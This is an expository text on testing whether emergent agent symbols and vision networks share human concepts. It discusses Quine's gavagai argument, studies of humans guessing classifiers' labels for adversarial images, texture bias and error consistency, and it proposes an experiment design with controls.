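W. V. Quine, an American philosopher, argued that even unlimited success would not determine what a word means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust that translation to preserve either reading of "gavagai". Quine concludes that rival translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, with no fact about which is correct, and calls this the indeterminacy of translation.

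If Quine is right, no decoding accuracy could show whether a symbol means "cow" or "undetached part of a cow", because a sender and a person who differed in this way would choose the same picture in every possible trial. But the same is true of two English speakers, so his argument gives us no special reason to doubt that people and agents share meanings.

Researchers can test whether a symbol stands for "animal" or for a shortcut such as "green background" by checking which symbol the sender emits for pictures where only one of the two applies, such as a cow in the snow.

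## Experiments that can tell a shared concept from a shortcut

Researchers who compare human and machine vision have faced much the same problem. People can often guess how a network labels strange images, and two groups of psychologists disagreed about whether this means people and networks see alike. In the course of their dispute, they developed several controls that would also suit experiments with emergent symbols.

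### Guessing a classifier's labels

Fooling images are patterns that most people would not recognize as any familiar object but an image classifier labels with great confidence. AlexNet, an early recognition network, labelled an orange-yellow blob "bagel" and a set of crossed red lines "baseball". The researchers who made these images called some such images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

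Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight experiments. In most of them, participants saw a picture, heard that a machine had given it a surprising name, and guessed which name it was. As in a decoding experiment, they had to work out how a network connects pictures and labels. Some experiments used ordinary pictures altered to mislead a classifier.

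| Images and options | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| The same, but people only said what they saw | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Images like television static, 8 options | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
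| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs altered in one corner, 2 labels | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Altered 3D objects, 2 labels | 50% | 60% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone concluded, mainly from the last column, that human intuition is a better guide to machine classification than researchers had assumed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the averages in the third column. The original paper had reported only the first of these averages.

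The two columns give very different impressions. With 48 images and 48 labels, anyone who agreed with the network on at least two images counted as above chance, and so did half of those who agreed on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the network on 24 or more images. Corrected for guessing, their average agreement was about 8%.

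Agreement also varied a lot between images. The fooling image for "chainlink fence" looked like a chain-link fence, and people did well on it. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

### Changing the options and the images

People can often rule out random wrong answers by a single feature. One fooling image contained a bright orange curve, which the network labelled a volcano. Next to three random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests something orange and glowing. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random labels with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also suggest something orange and glowing, and did the same for nine other images. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time with random alternatives but only 28.5% with similar ones, and guessing would give 25%. Corrected for guessing, agreement fell from 33% to 5%. The network had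 assigned its labels with over 99% confidence, although the similar alternatives were among its 1,000 options.

The choice of image mattered just as much. For each of ten categories, a hundred people looked at five fooling images and picked the ones most and least like the category. New participants then agreed with the network well above chance on the images picked as most alike and below chance on those picked as least alike, though the network was equally confident about both. If people and the network had shared a concept of a penguin, for example, replacing one "penguin" image with another should not have made so much difference.

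In two further experiments, people scored close to chance with images made to fool a digit classifier, and exactly at chance with new noise-like images made to fool two object classifiers. The last experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People still scored below chance when the alternatives were similar, so a label that many networks share does not necessarily make sense to people.

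Firestone was one of the paper's reviewers, and the journal published the exchange. He argued that he and Zhou had claimed only that the images were not totally unrecognisable, and that the new averages confirmed this because they were still above chance. He also objected that Dujmović and colleagues had chosen difficult labels and images by eye, so it was no surprise that participants with the same human visual system found those items difficult too.

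Dujmović and colleagues responded by having other people choose the images, and added the experiment with ten networks. They did not accept that the original claim was so modest, since the 2019 paper had also written of "surprisingly universal agreement" and of "deeper features" that people could appreciate. In their view, above-chance agreement can arise even if people and networks work in fundamentally different ways. (They had called an earlier conference version of the paper *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, which their own results contradict if "decipher" only means doing better than chance.)

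I would not expect more data of the same kind to settle this, because the two sides are mostly answering different questions.

Firestone is right that the images mean something to people, and Dujmović and colleagues are right that choices between random labels are little evidence of how people and networks recognise objects. The 68% in the noun experiment has the same limit, because the researchers paired picture regions at random. Nobody knows how people would have done if the other picture had suited the noun equally well.

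Some later work has found more overlap between people and machines. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) argues that comparisons can underestimate how much the two have in common, because people can't always report what they perceive. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that even slight image changes designed to mislead networks also affect people. Neither paper shows that people and machines rely on the same features to the same degree.

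### The shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant

Researchers can also create items that tell a concept from a shortcut by combining cues from two objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software that gives one picture the texture of another. One of their cue-conflict images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Whether someone calls it a cat or an elephant should show whether they rely on shape or texture.

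The experiment used 1,280 such images and 16 categories. Participants were told there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 17.2% for VGG-16. Both people and networks recognised almost all of the ordinary photographs, so accuracy on those photographs did not reveal the difference. Training ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, raised its share of shape answers to 81%.

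The agents in the 2016 game also received their input from a VGG network. A symbol that seemed to name a kind of animal may therefore have depended more on fur than on shape, though nobody has tested this.

Cue-conflict images also have problems. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the transferred textures also contain colours and bits of outline, and often fill more of the picture than the shape does. Human participants answered by clicking on icons, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), researchers whitened the background of the images and then gradually restored it. The more of the textured background they restored, the more often ResNet-50 chose the texture, so a fair test has to balance how much of each cue is visible.

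### Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

Error consistency, a measure from *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same item with how often this would happen by chance. Researchers can use it without knowing which shortcut to look for, which they need to know to build separating items.

If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both wrong in this share of trials:

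c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency compares this with the observed share, c_obs:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Suppose that two observers each classify 80 of 100 pictures correctly. Then c_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and κ depends on how their errors overlap:

| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same 20 pictures | 80 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
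| Half of them on the same pictures | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Unrelated | 64 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Never on the same picture | 60 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Accuracy is 80% in every row, so it doesn't show whether observers find the same pictures difficult or make unrelated errors. Even a high κ does not prove that two observers use the same strategy, just as two algorithms can sort a list by quite different steps and always produce the same result.

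In 2020, error consistency between people and standard networks was close to zero for cue-conflict images and line drawings, although people were fairly consistent with each other and networks even more so. Newer models do better. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, compared several on 17 sets of altered images, which people had seen for a fifth of a second:

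| Observer | κ with people | Shape answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large classifier | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP with blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Imagen chooses the shape even more often than people do, but its errors resemble people's errors much less than people's errors resemble each other's. A network can therefore pass a test for one shortcut and still differ from people in other ways.

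Blurring the images raised both of OpenCLIP's scores without further training. Wolff and colleagues suggest blurring helps because the human eye and early visual system also lose fine detail when people see a picture only briefly. The network's concepts presumably stayed the same, so a bias towards texture can partly reflect the information that reaches a network.

Other recent comparisons also show a gap between models and people. In *LAION-C* (2025), which uses new kinds of distortion, κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that models trained on both images and language matched human errors most consistently across levels of distortion, but that no model came close to the agreement between people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that models can be more accurate at recognising silhouettes without agreeing more with people's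 answers. Giving agents a modern vision network therefore does not guarantee that their symbols will follow the features people use.

### A proposed experiment: pairs that separate the rules

No study of emergent symbols appears to have combined these methods, so this design is a proposal. Researchers would train several pairs of agents from different starting points, with senders that see only the target. People would learn each symbol from a dozen example pictures and then choose between candidates without feedback. The trained receiver would complete the same trials.

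The most important trials would use separating items. In the invented example, people read symbols 7 and 3 as "animal" and "vehicle". The table shows whether they would find the target under each of three rules the sender might actually be following. The answer is the same whichever picture is the target.

| Candidates | Sender responds to animals | Sender responds to green pixels | Sender responds to meadows |
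|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a green meadow, lorry on a motorway | right | right | right |
| Cow in the snow, tractor in a green meadow | right | wrong | wrong |
| Cow in a scorched meadow, van in front of a green wall | right | wrong | right |

On the second pair, a shared concept predicts accuracy near 100%, and either shortcut predicts accuracy near 0%. If people make a mistake on one trial in ten, the predictions become 90% and 10%. Each right answer still multiplies the odds of the concept over the shortcut by nine, and each wrong answer divides them by nine.

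A low score could also occur because the sender fails to recognise a cow in the snow when the picture is unusual. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites Firestone's distinction between performance and competence: a system can have an ability that a particular test fails to bring out. To check for this, the researchers should include equally unusual pictures on which all the rules agree, such as a cow in a green meadow seen from above. If people do badly only on the separating pairs, a shortcut is the better explanation. If they do badly on both, the cause may be that the pictures are unusual. The researchers should also vary the size of the animals and backgrounds so that neither cue dominates.

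### Similar distractors and failed rounds

Another set of trials would use distractors from the target's own category, so that recognizing the category doesn't help. If symbol 7 means "animal" and both candidates are animals, people and the trained receiver should both drop to 50% accuracy. If both stay well above that, even when the two backgrounds match, they probably share a narrower concept, such as "horse". If only the receiver stays above 50%, the symbol carries information that people did not pick up, as it would if it were a hash of the pixels.

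To answer Firestone's objection, the researchers should fix a rule for choosing distractors before seeing any results, and also report scores with random distractors. The receiver's score then shows whether a difficult trial was solvable.

The trials should be a random sample of rounds, including those the receiver got wrong, which the noun experiment left out. If the receiver is always right and people are right 68% of the time, c_obs and c_exp are both 0.68, so κ is 0 regardless of which rounds people get wrong. With failed rounds included, κ could show whether people and the receiver tend to fail on the same rounds, with κ between people as the benchmark. A value near zero would count against a shared concept.

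A high κ would be weaker evidence, because a shortcut can also produce one. Suppose people read symbols 7 and 3 as "animal" and "vehicle" while both agents use only the background. When the candidates are a random animal and a random vehicle from the invented collection, people and the receiver are each right about 95% of the time, and κ is 0.46. Both tend to fail when the target has an unusual background. People then pick the wrong kind of object, and the receiver usually has to guess because the two candidates have the same background.

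If half of the animals and half of the vehicles in the test had green backgrounds, κ would fall to zero under a shortcut but stay positive under a shared concept, as long as some pictures are hard to recognise. The researchers should therefore also measure κ on a balanced set of pictures.

### Control codes

People should also decode several artificial codes with the same kind of help. Each code should have as many symbols as the emergent one and use them about as often, since both affect the score.

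- **Shuffled symbols.** The researchers reassign the sender's symbols to pictures at random. People should score at chance. If they don't, something in the test gives the answer away, and a high score for the real code is no evidence of a concept either.
- **A pixel hash.** If people read the hash as well as the real code, low-level regularities are enough to explain their success. A clear advantage for the real code would count against such a shortcut, but not against one based on meadows.
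- **Clusters of image features.** The researchers sort pictures by simple features, such as average colour, and separately by the output of the agents' vision network. If people read the colour clusters just as well, a low-level shortcut could explain the result. An advantage over them would favour a concept, though again without excluding meadows.

If people decode clusters from the vision network as well as they decode the emergent symbols, the game probably added little, even if the symbols do match human concepts. Dessì and colleagues' label scores already suggest that it added little.

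Testing people on a code whose symbols are known to stand for animals and vehicles would also be useful. It would show how well people can do with a dozen examples when the concept is there, and so how much of a low score on the agents' code is due to the difficulty of the task.

### New pictures and people's own words

The researchers should repeat the test with pictures from other collections, chosen by a fixed rule. Pictures of animals in zoos, in living rooms and in drawings would break many of the links between animals and meadows. If the symbols follow a shared concept, people's accuracy should stay high. If it falls but the receiver's doesn't, the agents are probably still using a rule that people haven't grasped. If both fall, the sender may just be bad at recognising the new pictures, which would leave the question open.

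So far, the researchers have had to think of the rival rules themselves. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, warn that human bias can affect how researchers interpret comparisons between humans and machines. Asking people to describe each symbol in their own words would produce more possible rules, without a list of options that hints at the answer.

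One group would look at pictures with and without symbol 7 and write down what they think it means. A second group, which has never seen the symbol, would get only one of these descriptions and predict which pictures in a new set the sender emits symbol 7 for. Others in the second group would make predictions for the same pictures from a rival description, such as "green background".

The test needs new items on which the rival descriptions of a symbol predict different choices by the sender. If "animal" predicts those choices better than any rival, that favours a shared concept. If "green background" does better, the first group, who described the symbols, mistook a shortcut for a concept. This group should also describe some symbols whose pictures have been shuffled, without being told which ones, because people may find a theme in almost any dozen pictures. If descriptions of the real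 symbols predict no better than descriptions of the shuffled ones, the themes were probably imaginary.

Researchers should report all of these results separately for each symbol. Dujmović and colleagues found that a few easily recognised images accounted for much of the agreement between people and networks. A vocabulary of 100 symbols could similarly contain some that follow human concepts and many that don't.
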